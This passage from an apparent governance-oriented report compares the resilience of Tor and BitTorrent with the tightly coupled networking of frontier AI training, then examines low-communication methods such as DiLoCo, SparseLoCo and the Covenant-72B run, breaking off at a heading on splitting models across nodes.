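Tor's bandwidth is less dispersed than its relay count suggests. *Who Carries Tor?* (Wang and Cho, 2026) estimates how much of the traffic towards Tor's relays crosses each autonomous system. In the 2024 snapshot, the Dutch autonomous system SURF was on 59% of the paths to exit relays, weighted by bandwidth. A Dutch internet-freedom group had expanded from fewer than 20 relays to more than 300 within about a year, and SURF connected them all to the rest of the internet. An outage at SURF could have cut off more than half of Tor's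 exit bandwidth. No autonomous system has been on more than 8% of the paths to entry relays since 2023.

### The directory authorities

Tor also has a small centre of nine directory authorities, which are servers run by volunteers. Every hour they publish a list of active relays, and clients use only relays on that list. The authorities carry little traffic compared with the relays, but Tor would soon stop working properly if its clients had no current list.

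The authorities sometimes exclude relays. In late 2019 Tor's relays ran 85 different versions of the software, some of them years out of date, which slowed security fixes. The Tor Project then began to reject relays with unsupported versions, and in recent years it has done so about once a year. The largest of these exclusions removed roughly 10% of all relays. Dejaeghere and colleagues simulated the exclusions with historical data and found that they gave attackers only a marginal advantage, smaller than the one from relays ordinarily joining and leaving. Operators can usually return once they update.

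These exclusions are about the nearest thing to an experiment on losing a tenth of the relays at once, but the Tor Project announced them in advance and the authorities kept working throughout. A state that seized most of the authorities would be making a quite different attack. Tor's survival is weak evidence about such an attack, because the governments most hostile to Tor have little of it in their territory. Three-quarters of its capacity is in the European Union and another 15% is in the United States, whose National Science Foundation has helped to fund Tor Metrics.

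### Blocking in China, Iran and Russia

Governments that have no power over the relays can still stop their own residents from connecting. The list of relays is public, so a censor can easily download it and tell internet providers to block every address. Tor counters this with bridges, which are relays left off the public list. A censor has to discover them one at a time, and many also disguise their traffic as something else. There were about 1,930 bridges in March 2025, according to *Tor Network Statistics* (2025), a blog post that draws on Tor Metrics.

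The user counts for the three countries are patchy. The earlier figures for China and Iran come from Oil and Fish's *Who Uses Tor in Not-Free Countries*, an undated compilation. Russia's rank comes from a table that a participant copied into a 2016 mailing-list thread, *Why most democratic contries are most active users of TOR*. The bridge user counts are the Tor Project's estimates for mid-2026.

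| Country | Earlier direct users per day | Earlier bridge users per day | Bridge users per day, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,271 |
| Iran | 50,000 | 4,000 | 9,220 |
| Russia | Second-highest in the world, January 2016 | – | 95,651 |

None of the three is now among the ten countries with the most direct users, where Spain is tenth with about 147,000. Iran's old figure was also below that level, so its absence is not evidence of a decline. Russia, however, has fallen a long way, from second place to below tenth.

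Russian internet providers began to block Tor on 1 December 2021. According to the Tor Project's timeline, some of them blocked the directory authorities, the public relays and the bridges built into Tor's software. Bridge use rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and blocked several social media sites. By 2026 Russians made up almost half of bridge users worldwide, as many had responded to the blocking by switching to bridges rather than giving up Tor.

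In June 2025 a few Russian providers started blocking WebTunnel bridges, which make Tor traffic look like an ordinary visit to a website. In July the Tor Project received 2,255 requests for help from Russian speakers, more than in any earlier month, including the one when the original block began. By August WebTunnel was still the most reliable way to reach Tor in both Russia and China, according to the Tor Project's *User Support Report for August 2025* (2025). The project had also stopped giving these bridges to new Telegram accounts, presumably because a censor can open an account and ask for bridges as easily as a user can.

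China has been more successful. It blocks unpublished relays as well as published ones, according to research that *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) summarizes. It has only about 2,300 bridge users a day, out of more than a billion people online. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because anyone who reaches Tor through a foreign proxy appears to be abroad, as China's hidden miners did.

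Iran also cut the whole country off from the internet for a few days during its war with Israel in June 2025, according to *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* by meskio and shelikhoo (2025) of Tor's anti-censorship team. Another blackout began on 8 January 2026. Bridges cannot help while the international links are down. In February, with heavy filtering still in place, the Tor Project was directing Iranians to WebTunnel because Snowflake, which relays traffic through volunteers' web browsers, had become unreliable.

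None of these blocks threatened the Tor network itself. The relays stayed online, and users in other countries lost nothing when Iranians could not connect. But Tor is barely usable for most people in China. If a government blocked a decentralized training run in the same way, participants abroad would also be affected, because the run would lose computation it needs from the machines behind the block.

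### How BitTorrent splits a file

To publish a file, BitTorrent software first cuts it into pieces, often of about a megabyte each. It computes a hash of each piece, much as a Bitcoin miner hashes a block's header, and stores the hashes in a small file called a torrent. A four-gigabyte film cut into one-megabyte pieces needs about 4,000 hashes, which take up about 80 kilobytes.

The people sharing a file at a given moment form its swarm. A downloader asks other members for the pieces it lacks, in any order, and checks each one against its hash in the torrent. If a piece fails the check, the downloader discards it and asks another member. Meanwhile, it passes on the pieces it already has. It doesn't need to trust anyone in the swarm, because the hashes existed before the download began.

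Capacity therefore grows with demand. Suppose 1,000 people want the four-gigabyte film. One server with a 100-megabit connection would need almost four days to send all the copies. If each of the 1,000 uploads at 10 megabits per second, the swarm can in principle deliver them in under an hour, and serving 100,000 people would take about as long. Each member also needs to connect to only a small part of the swarm. In the simulations in *Understanding the Properties of the BitTorrent Overlay* (2007), each one kept between about 40 and 80 neighbours, whether the swarm had 1,200 members at its peak or 6,282, and the larger swarm was just as robust.

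Downloaders still need a way to find one another. Originally each torrent relied on a tracker, a server that kept the list of members and could fail or disappear. Many programs now also use a distributed hash table, which spreads the lists over the users' own machines. Each machine has a random 160-bit number, and each torrent has an identifier of the same length. The machines whose numbers are closest to a torrent's identifier store its members' addresses, as *Efficient Indexing of the BitTorrent Distributed Hash Table* (2010) explains. To find these machines, a newcomer asks the closest ones it knows for closer ones, and repeats this until there are none.

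The search stays short even when the table is large. It takes about 20 steps among ten million machines, according to *IPFS* (2014), which describes a later file-sharing system. The paper also reports that tables of this design in BitTorrent, Gnutella and other programs had formed networks of more than 20 million machines, a figure that is over a decade old and not for BitTorrent alone. In a single day, the crawler in *Pushing BitTorrent Locality to the Limit* (2008) found BitTorrent users in 9,605 autonomous systems, compared with 1,022 for Tor's relays.

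BitTorrent's distributed hash table doesn't hide who is sharing a file. *I Know Where You are and What You are Sharing* (2011) used it to collect, every hour, the internet addresses of people sharing the 50,000 most popular torrents. BitTorrent has lasted even though anyone can see who takes part.

### Volume and waiting

*Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (2009) followed 255 newly published torrents and counted 246,750 users. If each user downloaded one gigabyte, they moved about 250 terabytes in total, most of it presumably over home connections. A network can therefore move a great deal of data between strangers' machines without becoming fragile, so the volume of traffic is not enough reason to object to decentralized training.

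The better reason is that a slow machine in a BitTorrent swarm doesn't hold up the others, as it does in tightly coupled training. Suppose 1,000 machines must each receive two gigabytes. All but one have links of 100 megabits per second, and a censor has throttled the last to one megabit. In a swarm, 999 of them could finish in about three minutes without waiting for the last, which would need almost four and a half hours. In tightly coupled training with the same links and data, the other 999 would stand idle until the last one finished, and again at the next step.

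Dropouts work in much the same way. Suppose each machine independently has a 1% chance of disappearing during some short period.

| Work | What it needs | Chance that it continues undisturbed |
|---|---|---|
| One BitTorrent piece with five holders | Any one of the five | Almost 100% |
| One Tor circuit | Three particular relays | 97% |
| One synchronized training run on 100 machines | All 100 | 37% |
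| One synchronized training run on 1,000 machines | All 1,000 | 0.004% |

The figures are only illustrative, since a real attack would hit many machines at once. The ranking does not depend on them, because a BitTorrent user needs a peer that has the piece, a Tor user needs three relays and can replace them within seconds, and a conventional training run needs all of its machines.

BitTorrent does come to depend on particular machines when a file loses popularity. A swarm is safe only while its members together hold every piece, and users who have the complete file often leave. If the last holder of a piece goes offline, the others can't finish the download until that person returns. Torrents usually die this way, without any government intervention. One more complete copy anywhere is enough to fix the problem, and the same is true for the files of a finished AI model.

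A training run has no such spare copy of its machines' work. The gradient a machine is about to send exists nowhere else, so if that machine drops out, the others must recompute the gradient, go on without it, or wait, as they do in conventional training.

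## How frontier training ties its machines together

Losing one gradient matters because every other machine needs it to finish the same step, and conventional training takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

### One training step

Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It proceeds in steps, each using one batch of text. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, the largest batches held 63 million tokens. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 235,000 steps by Epoch AI's calculation. Each step has four parts.

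1. In the forward pass, the machines run the text through the model's layers in order. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces the predictions.
2. In the backward pass, the machines compare the predictions with the real text and work back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and yields the gradient.
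3. In the gradient exchange, machines that processed different parts of the batch combine their gradients.
4. In the update, every machine applies the combined gradient to its copy of the parameters.

In the simplest version, with n replicas (full copies of the model) and gradients g₁ to gₙ, the update is

new parameters = old parameters − r × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where r is a small number that sets the size of the step. Real runs use more elaborate rules, but these need the same sum.

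A gradient is correct only for the parameter values at which a machine computed it. If two replicas each applied only their own gradient, they would become slightly different models, and their next gradients would be for different parameter values. Conventional training avoids this by synchronizing the replicas at every step. Low-communication methods, which the next section covers, let the replicas differ for a while.

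### Four ways to divide the work

A frontier model doesn't fit on one chip. At 32 bits per number, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 2.7 terabytes, while Nvidia's newest accelerator, the Rubin GPU, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore split both the model and the batch across chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four main methods.

In data parallelism, each replica processes its own share of the batch, and the replicas exchange gradients once per step, with one value for each model parameter. Because there is only one exchange per step, latency adds little to the step time as long as the link has enough bandwidth.

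Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different machines. Each machine sends its activations to the next one, and in the backward pass gradients travel the other way. If a whole batch went through at once, all the machines but one would be idle, so engineers split it into microbatches and feed them in one after another. Each microbatch crosses every boundary between machines twice, once as activations and once as gradients. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from Pluralis Research, describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model with 5,120 activations per token at a boundary. At two bytes per number, a sequence of 4,096 tokens produces 42 megabytes. A home connection with a 60-megabit uplink would need almost six seconds to send that, while the contributors' machines typically needed about 0.3 seconds to compute a microbatch. Pluralis had to compress the activations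 about a hundredfold to make this workable.

In tensor parallelism, several machines share each matrix multiplication inside a layer and must combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Epoch AI counts four exchanges per layer in each step, two on the way forward and two on the way back, so a model with 120 layers needs 480 exchanges, one after another. Epoch AI assumes that each exchange within a cluster takes nine microseconds, which adds about four milliseconds per step. Over the 10,000-kilometre link described earlier, the exchanges would add 24 seconds, more than the roughly 20 seconds an entire step takes on Meta's clusters of roughly 100,000 accelerators (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

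Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks called experts. A routing mechanism sends each token to a few of them. When the experts are on different machines, tokens must travel to their experts and the results back in every layer, so any machine may have to send data to any other.

Large runs combine several methods of splitting the work. Falcon-180B's developers split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrix multiplications 8 ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 accelerators. Each method's traffic grows with the number of ways it splits the work, but the number of accelerators is the product of the splits, so several moderate splits generate less traffic than one extreme split for the same number of accelerators.

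### Which link carries what

Engineers put the most demanding traffic on the fastest link. The speeds below are for a Rubin GPU, from Nvidia's specifications, and for a typical home uplink, from Epoch AI's example.

| Link | Speed | Time to send one gigabyte | Usual traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between accelerators in one rack of 72 | 3 terabytes per second | Under a millisecond | Tensor parallelism, and expert parallelism where it fits |
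| Data-centre network | 0.225 terabytes per second each way | About 4 milliseconds | Pipeline and data parallelism |
| Home uplink | 7.5 megabytes per second | More than two minutes | None in conventional training |

Delays grow with distance too. In Meta's network, a message takes seven times as long between racks in the same zone of a building as it does within a rack, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta therefore keeps all of a replica's accelerators in one zone or building and sends only the gradient exchange between buildings. Microsoft built its newest AI data centres on two storeys partly to shorten the cables, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

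The best division of work depends on the hardware. Meta trained Llama 3 with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, along with a method that splits long texts. DeepSeek's accelerators had slower links within each server, so its engineers left out tensor parallelism, split the experts 64 ways and limited how many servers each token could visit. Design choices like these can make up for somewhat slower links inside a data centre, but a home uplink is about 30,000 times slower than a Rubin GPU's network connection, and the delay between homes is thousands of times longer than in Epoch AI's cluster.

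### 5,000 years over a home connection

To show what this means for training over the internet, Epoch AI works out the simplest case. Suppose that nodes with 60-megabit uplinks train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size using data parallelism alone. Machines usually sum gradients by passing them around a ring, and each one sends about twice the size of the gradient, because partial sums go round first and finished totals follow. With 32-bit gradients, one update then takes

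2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. The 235,000 updates would take more than 5,000 years, without counting any time for computing.

Recruiting more participants would not help, because each must send the whole gradient no matter how many others there are. Even if computing took no time, finishing the run in 100 days would require every participant to have an uplink of about 1.2 terabits per second, some 19,000 times faster than the one in the example. Data centres avoid the problem by splitting each replica across many accelerators, each of which sends only its own part of the gradient. With 1,000 accelerators per replica, a Rubin GPU would take about 24 milliseconds to complete the exchange.

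Epoch AI presents the 5,000 years as the result of a naive method, so a better method could take less time. The example favors home computers in one respect, because it ignores that none of them could hold the model.

Comparing each machine's traffic with its electricity use shows the contrast with mining most clearly. The table's traffic figures combine data sent and received.

| Machine | Data exchanged per hour | Energy used per hour | Data per kilowatt-hour |
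|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining machine in a pool | 168 kilobytes | 3 kWh | 56 kilobytes |
| Training node on a home uplink that is always full | 54 gigabytes | 2.5 kWh | 22 gigabytes |
| One accelerator in a data centre, gradients only | 1.9 terabytes | 2.5 kWh | 770 gigabytes |

The figures rest on these assumptions:

- The miner makes 200 trillion tries a second and uses 15 joules per trillion, the efficiency in Epoch AI's estimate of the value of mining infrastructure. Its traffic is the earlier estimate for the original Stratum protocol.
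- Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, which comes to 2.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the other equipment. The home node draws the same power all the time. If it drew less while waiting for data, its traffic per kilowatt-hour would be higher.
- The home node receives data as fast as it sends it, at 60 megabits per second.
- The data-centre accelerator is one of 1,000 that share a replica of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and a step takes 20 seconds, as at Meta. The row leaves out all the traffic within the replica.

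For the same electricity, the home node exchanges almost 400,000 times as much data as the miner, and the data-centre accelerator about 14 million times as much. Even so, the home node completes only half a percent of one update in an hour of sending. The ratios would change with a different model or replica size, but no plausible choice would bring them close to one.

### The pace of the slowest machine

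In tightly coupled training, one slow machine delays all the others, and in a large cluster this can happen at almost every step. Suppose that each machine in a cluster of 100,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking 30 seconds to finish a step that normally takes 20. About ten machines will be late in a typical step, and the chance that none is late is less than one in 20,000. Almost every step then takes 30 seconds, so the run proceeds at about two-thirds of its normal speed even though 99.99% of the machines are on time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built those models, notes that a single slow machine can hold back thousands of accelerators.

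A machine that fails altogether does more harm. During 54 days of training on 16,384 accelerators, Llama 3's largest model was interrupted 466 times. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the rate as one hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours, which is somewhat too high because it counts all 419 unexpected interruptions as hardware failures.

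At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would be interrupted every half hour. Meta's newer figures are worse, because Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for a cluster of that size. Recovery also takes longer in a larger cluster. After a failure, the software stops every machine, finds a replacement for the faulty one, reconnects them all and reloads the last saved copy of the model. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole recovery took up to ten minutes at the larger size, which leaves

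(18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%

of the time for training. With 32,000 accelerators, Meta had still managed 95% to 97%.

Meta made the replicas less dependent on one another. When an accelerator fails, only its replica restarts, while the others continue with the remaining data. The returning replica copies the current state of the model from the others, contributes a zero gradient for the step it missed, and then synchronizes through the normal exchange. Stalls fell from ten minutes to three, and the share of time spent training rose to 80%. Meta measured the stalls on about 98,000 accelerators, but its evidence that the model's quality did not suffer comes from experiments with 256.

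So synchronized training doesn't necessarily need every machine at every moment, although the simplest version of the sceptics' argument assumes it does. But the machines within each replica are as tightly coupled as ever, and one failed chip still stops thousands of others for several minutes. Meta could also monitor its own machines closely, using diagnostic software that collects data from every accelerator every 5 to 20 seconds. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the software identified the faulty server in 97.8% of them.

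Training over the internet can use similar techniques. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes runs that proceed once, for example, 90% of the replicas have reported, and add late results to the next batch. The paper concludes that slow machines would not change its findings at realistic failure rates. But it bases those rates on Llama 3, which was trained in a professionally run data centre. Machines whose owners can withdraw them at any time are likely to drop out more often, and a government could cause many to leave at once. Avraham and colleagues explain that standard training software handles departures badly because it fixes the list of participants when the job starts. If one vanishes during an exchange, the others wait until a time limit expires, and then the whole job aborts.

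### Training across distant sites

Distance matters much less when one company controls the link. With the equipment that Epoch AI assumes, a single pair of optical fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second. The update that would take eight days to send over a home uplink would take less than a second over this pair. Sending all 235,000 updates would take a little over two days.

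Epoch AI has worked out a far larger hypothetical case, with data centres next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has between 300 and 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would join the sites. The data centres would draw 10 gigawatts in total and train a model of 72 trillion parameters, about a hundred times the size of DeepSeek-V3. A 100-day run would need 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange between sites to take at most 5% of that time, about a quarter of a second, so that it would lengthen the run by at most five days.

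A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the gradients takes roughly another 190 milliseconds if each link carries six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The total exchange time of about 220 milliseconds meets the target. The model loses no quality because the replicas synchronize at every step.

Such a network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and its installation and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, and the accelerators would cost another $150 billion. The network would cost about $110 for each of the 3.7 million accelerators.

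Epoch AI doubts that these particular power plants would lend their capacity. It also expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough electricity, since extra links can fail and fibre across several states needs many permits. The study is a feasibility estimate, and nobody has trained a model at that scale.

Companies train models across separate buildings and are extending the method to longer distances. Google used data parallelism across nearby data-centre buildings for Gemini 2.5, and Nvidia has tested it on a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio links several buildings, and Meta has already trained its Muse Wonder models on the cluster's first stage, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*.

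Microsoft has linked a data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire, and says the two can train models together. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, partly new and partly bought years earlier. Microsoft's announcements give no measured training speeds, so they are better evidence that the link exists than that it doesn't slow training.

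Smaller companies can now buy this kind of connection. The cloud provider WhiteFibre sells access to a cluster that spans two data centres 83 kilometres apart, connected by 12 strands of fibre (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join distant sites.

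A network of strangers can't easily do the same. Epoch AI estimates that installing fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre, whether the cable serves 100,000 accelerators or one. A contributor with a single graphics card who needed one kilometre of new cable would pay nearly 500 times as much per accelerator as the owner of the 10-gigawatt network. Renting existing fibre is cheaper, but a contributor would still have to deal with a telecommunications company.

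The same is true of the large operators. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports that the fibre company Zayo is building more than 8,000 miles of new cable, with Nvidia as an early customer. Zayo will own and operate the routes, and it also supplies the fibre between WhiteFibre's two data centres. Anyone wanting to know which sites Zayo's cables join would need to ask only Zayo.

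## How low-communication training cuts the traffic, and what it leaves

Participants who cannot lay their own fibre can still train a model together if they send less data. Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years assumes that nodes exchange gradients after every step, send a correction for every parameter, and use 32 bits for each correction. Developers of low-communication training have relaxed all three assumptions while keeping a full copy of the model on every node. Other developers split the model, so that nobody needs to hold all of it, and compress the activations that pass between its parts.

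### Training alone for hundreds of steps

Arthur Douillard and colleagues published the best-known full-copy method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Every node starts a round with the same parameters, θ. Node i then runs H ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting anyone, and ends up with slightly different parameters, θᵢ. It calculates how far it has moved:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

Researchers call this difference a pseudo-gradient, because the nodes use it as they would use a gradient. They average the pseudo-gradients of all n nodes and update the shared model once:

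new θ = θ − a × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

If a is 1, the new model is the average of the nodes' models. DiLoCo adds momentum to this outer update, according to *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a LessWrong discussion of a later run. Momentum carries over part of the previous rounds' movement, so the model moves faster in directions that persist from round to round.

A pseudo-gradient is as large as a gradient, but the nodes exchange it once per round instead of once per step. In the DiLoCo experiments, rounds of up to 500 steps caused only a small loss of quality. Epoch AI counts a 500-step round as a 500-fold cut in bandwidth, which on its own would shorten the 5,000 years to about ten. Some quality is lost because each node trains only on its own data during a round, so the nodes' models drift apart, and averaging them does not produce the same model as synchronizing at every step. The original experiments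 also stopped at 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

INTELLECT-1 applied the method in 100-step rounds to a model 25 times as large and sent eight bits per value instead of 32. It ran on up to 14 nodes of eight H100s each. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1's exchanges averaged 8.3 minutes for every 38 minutes of computing, so its nodes spent about 82% of their time computing. Epoch AI gives a slightly shorter exchange time of seven minutes.

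### Sending one value in 64

Most values in a pseudo-gradient are small, and leaving them out for a while does little harm. SparseLoCo, which Amir Sarfi and colleagues published in 2025, exploits this. Each node still trains alone for H steps and calculates Δᵢ, but then it does three more things:

pᵢ = b × eᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top-k(pᵢ))

new eᵢ = pᵢ − sᵢ

Here eᵢ is a store of corrections that the node has not yet sent, and b is a number slightly below 1. Top-k keeps the k largest absolute values in each block of parameters, with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Q rounds the remaining values to a few bits. The node sends only sᵢ and puts whatever it left out, including the rounding error, back in the store. The nodes then average the messages and update the model as in DiLoCo.

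As an example of how the store works, suppose a block has four parameters, a node may send one value per round, b is 0.95, and rounding adds no error.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: new corrections | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Sent | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Left in the store | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Round 2: new corrections | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
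| New corrections plus 95% of the store | 0.30 | 0.875 | 0.195 | −0.29 |
| Sent | – | 0.875 | – | – |

Parameter 2 misses the first round, but its correction accumulates until it is large enough to be sent. Researchers call this error feedback. Lidin and colleagues say that it allows heavy pruning without losing information, which slightly overstates the case. At b = 0.95, an unsent correction fades by half about every 14 rounds, so a parameter that never reaches the top of its block loses most of the correction it should have received.

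Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from the company Covenant AI, uses blocks of 4,096 values and sends 64 from each. Every value needs two bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2^12 = 4,096. One node's message is then

(72 billion / 64) × 14 bits ≈ 2 gigabytes

compared with 288 gigabytes for the full pseudo-gradient at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction. Positions take up most of the message. In theory about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would shrink the message by a third, but Lidin and colleagues found that encoding schemes close to that limit took too much work.

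The savings multiply because the nodes also exchange data only once every 30 steps. The table shows each node's upload for 30 steps of training and the time that upload would take at 110 megabits per second.

| Method | Upload per 30 steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient after every step | 8,640 GB | 7.3 days |
| Full pseudo-gradient after 30 steps | 288 GB | 5.8 hours |
| SparseLoCo with Covenant-72B's settings | 2 GB | 2.4 minutes |

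Altogether, a node uploads about 4,400 times less than it would with conventional data parallelism.

### What Covenant-72B achieved

Covenant AI trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with participants it had not approved in advance. Participants registered through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for AI-related work, and a scoring scheme called Gauntlet selected which results to use. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run. Up to 20 could contribute to each round, and an average of 16.9 did.

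Each round had 20 minutes of computing followed by an average of 70 seconds of communication, so a node spent 94.5% of its time computing. According to the report on the run, the links ran at no more than 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. But every peer has to download about 37 gigabytes of messages from the 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. If the speeds were actually in megabytes per second, the download would take 75 seconds, close to the reported pause. The same report gives timings for an earlier test with an eight-billion-parameter model, and that exchange was also several times faster than the stated links would allow.

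A units error would not harm the training itself, but it would change who can take part. Peers would need to download at about four gigabits per second, which is normal in a data centre and rare in a home. On a real 500-megabit line, uploading and then downloading would take more than 12 minutes, and the share of time spent computing would fall to about 62%.

The 94.5% also covers only a single node's time, not the work that the network threw away. On average, 24.4 peers submitted results in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9, so almost a third of the submissions went unused. Some of the unused submissions may have been copies or junk that took little computing to produce. If they were all honest work, only about 65% of the total computing time went into the model.

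The benchmark scores are the best evidence that the method works. Lidin and colleagues gave all the models in the table the same multiple-choice tests on school science, everyday reasoning and general knowledge. The LLM360 project trained the K2 model in a conventional cluster.

| Test (% correct) | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
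| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on three tests and Llama 2 on two, and loses the others by modest margins. It was trained on less text than K2, which used 1.4 trillion tokens, or Llama 2, which used two trillion. But Covenant AI finished training with a short phase on hand-picked data, including instructions and mathematics, which may have raised its scores. The developers accept that the comparison is uncontrolled because the data and training recipes differ. They attribute the lower scores to those differences rather than to the network, which is plausible but untested at this size.

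Earlier decentralized runs did far worse. INTELLECT-1 is a much smaller model, so its scores are a poor comparison, but Psyche Consilience had 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its nodes, all from an approved list, compressed the data they exchanged at every step. The model scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%.

Covenant-72B shows that a loosely connected group could match Llama 2, a good model from 2023, almost three years later. Its gap to today's frontier in computing power is far larger than the gap in these scores.

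### Computing while the data travel

Covenant-72B's nodes sit idle while they exchange corrections. They could instead start the next round during the exchange. With the same change, INTELLECT-1's nodes would never have to wait, because their 8.3 minutes of communication would fit within the 38 minutes of computing.

But the corrections would arrive late, and each node would apply them to parameters that had already changed. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) say in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, a review of training across institutions, that large language models lose accuracy quickly once gradients are more than a few steps out of date. So developers usually overlap only part of the exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a Pluralis research post by Koneputugodage, separates DiLoCo's traffic into parameters, which nodes can exchange in the background, and gradients, which they still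 have to wait for.

Google DeepMind (2026) has gone further with Decoupled DiLoCo, a version for its own data centres. Engineers divide the accelerators into "islands" that train without waiting for one another, so a hardware failure stops only the island where it happens. Across eight data centres, the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second (about what a good home fibre connection carries) instead of the 198 that conventional data parallelism would need, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*.

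*Training Without a Supercluster* (2026), a commentary on Decoupled DiLoCo, argues that the method's tolerance of failures matters more than its reduction in bandwidth. NeuronFeed reports that in a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88% of its efficiency while the standard method fell to 27%. The reduction in bandwidth also matters for networks of strangers, but the simulation is less relevant to them because it models chips failing rather than owners leaving.

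### The cost of more copies

Adding nodes to a full-copy run speeds it up less and less. Epoch AI reads this from the scaling laws for DiLoCo that Zachary Charles and colleagues published in 2025. Going from one node to eight costs as much quality as training with 1.5 times less computation. If the same penalty applies at each further eightfold increase, then n nodes need

1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much computation as one large cluster would to train an equally good model.

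| Nodes | Extra computation needed | Equivalent number of perfectly connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1.8 times | 11 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 260 |
| 10,000 | 6 times | 1,660 |

The last row is Epoch AI's extrapolation, which it calls naive, and the middle rows use the same formula. Charles's measurements are for DiLoCo, and SparseLoCo may behave differently. Lidin and colleagues report small experiments in which SparseLoCo beat ordinary training on some tests, but nobody has trained a large model with 1,000 separate copies. Still, a network with enough hardware could make up for a sixfold penalty, which is far smaller than the 30,000-fold gap in link speed that made the naive method unworkable.

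Downloads grow with the number of nodes as well. In Covenant-72B every peer fetches every other peer's message, so with 1,000 peers each would download two terabytes per round. Even at 500 megabytes per second, that would take over an hour, compared with 20 minutes of computing. Covenant AI avoided the problem by capping contributors at 20. Koneputugodage's method uses gossip, in which each node contacts only a few others per exchange and information spreads over several rounds.

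Every node must also hold the whole model. At 32 bits per number, Covenant-72B's parameters take up 288 gigabytes, the entire memory of a Rubin GPU. Training needs several more sets of numbers of the same size. The optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) keeps two running averages for each parameter, SparseLoCo stores the corrections it has not yet sent, and each node saves the parameters from the start of the round. Covenant AI's software moves some of these sets out of the accelerators' memory when they are not in use. For a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, the parameters alone would need ten Rubin GPUs per node.

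The run slows down when participants leave. Around step 80,000, Covenant AI saw that it had fewer peers than planned and would not reach its target number of tokens on schedule. The learning rate was set to fall gradually over the run, so its engineers held it constant for 13,500 steps, which added 450 rounds, or about six and a half days of training. The problem was easy to fix because only a few peers were missing. If half of them had left permanently, the remaining training would have taken twice as long.

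### Splitting one model across nodes

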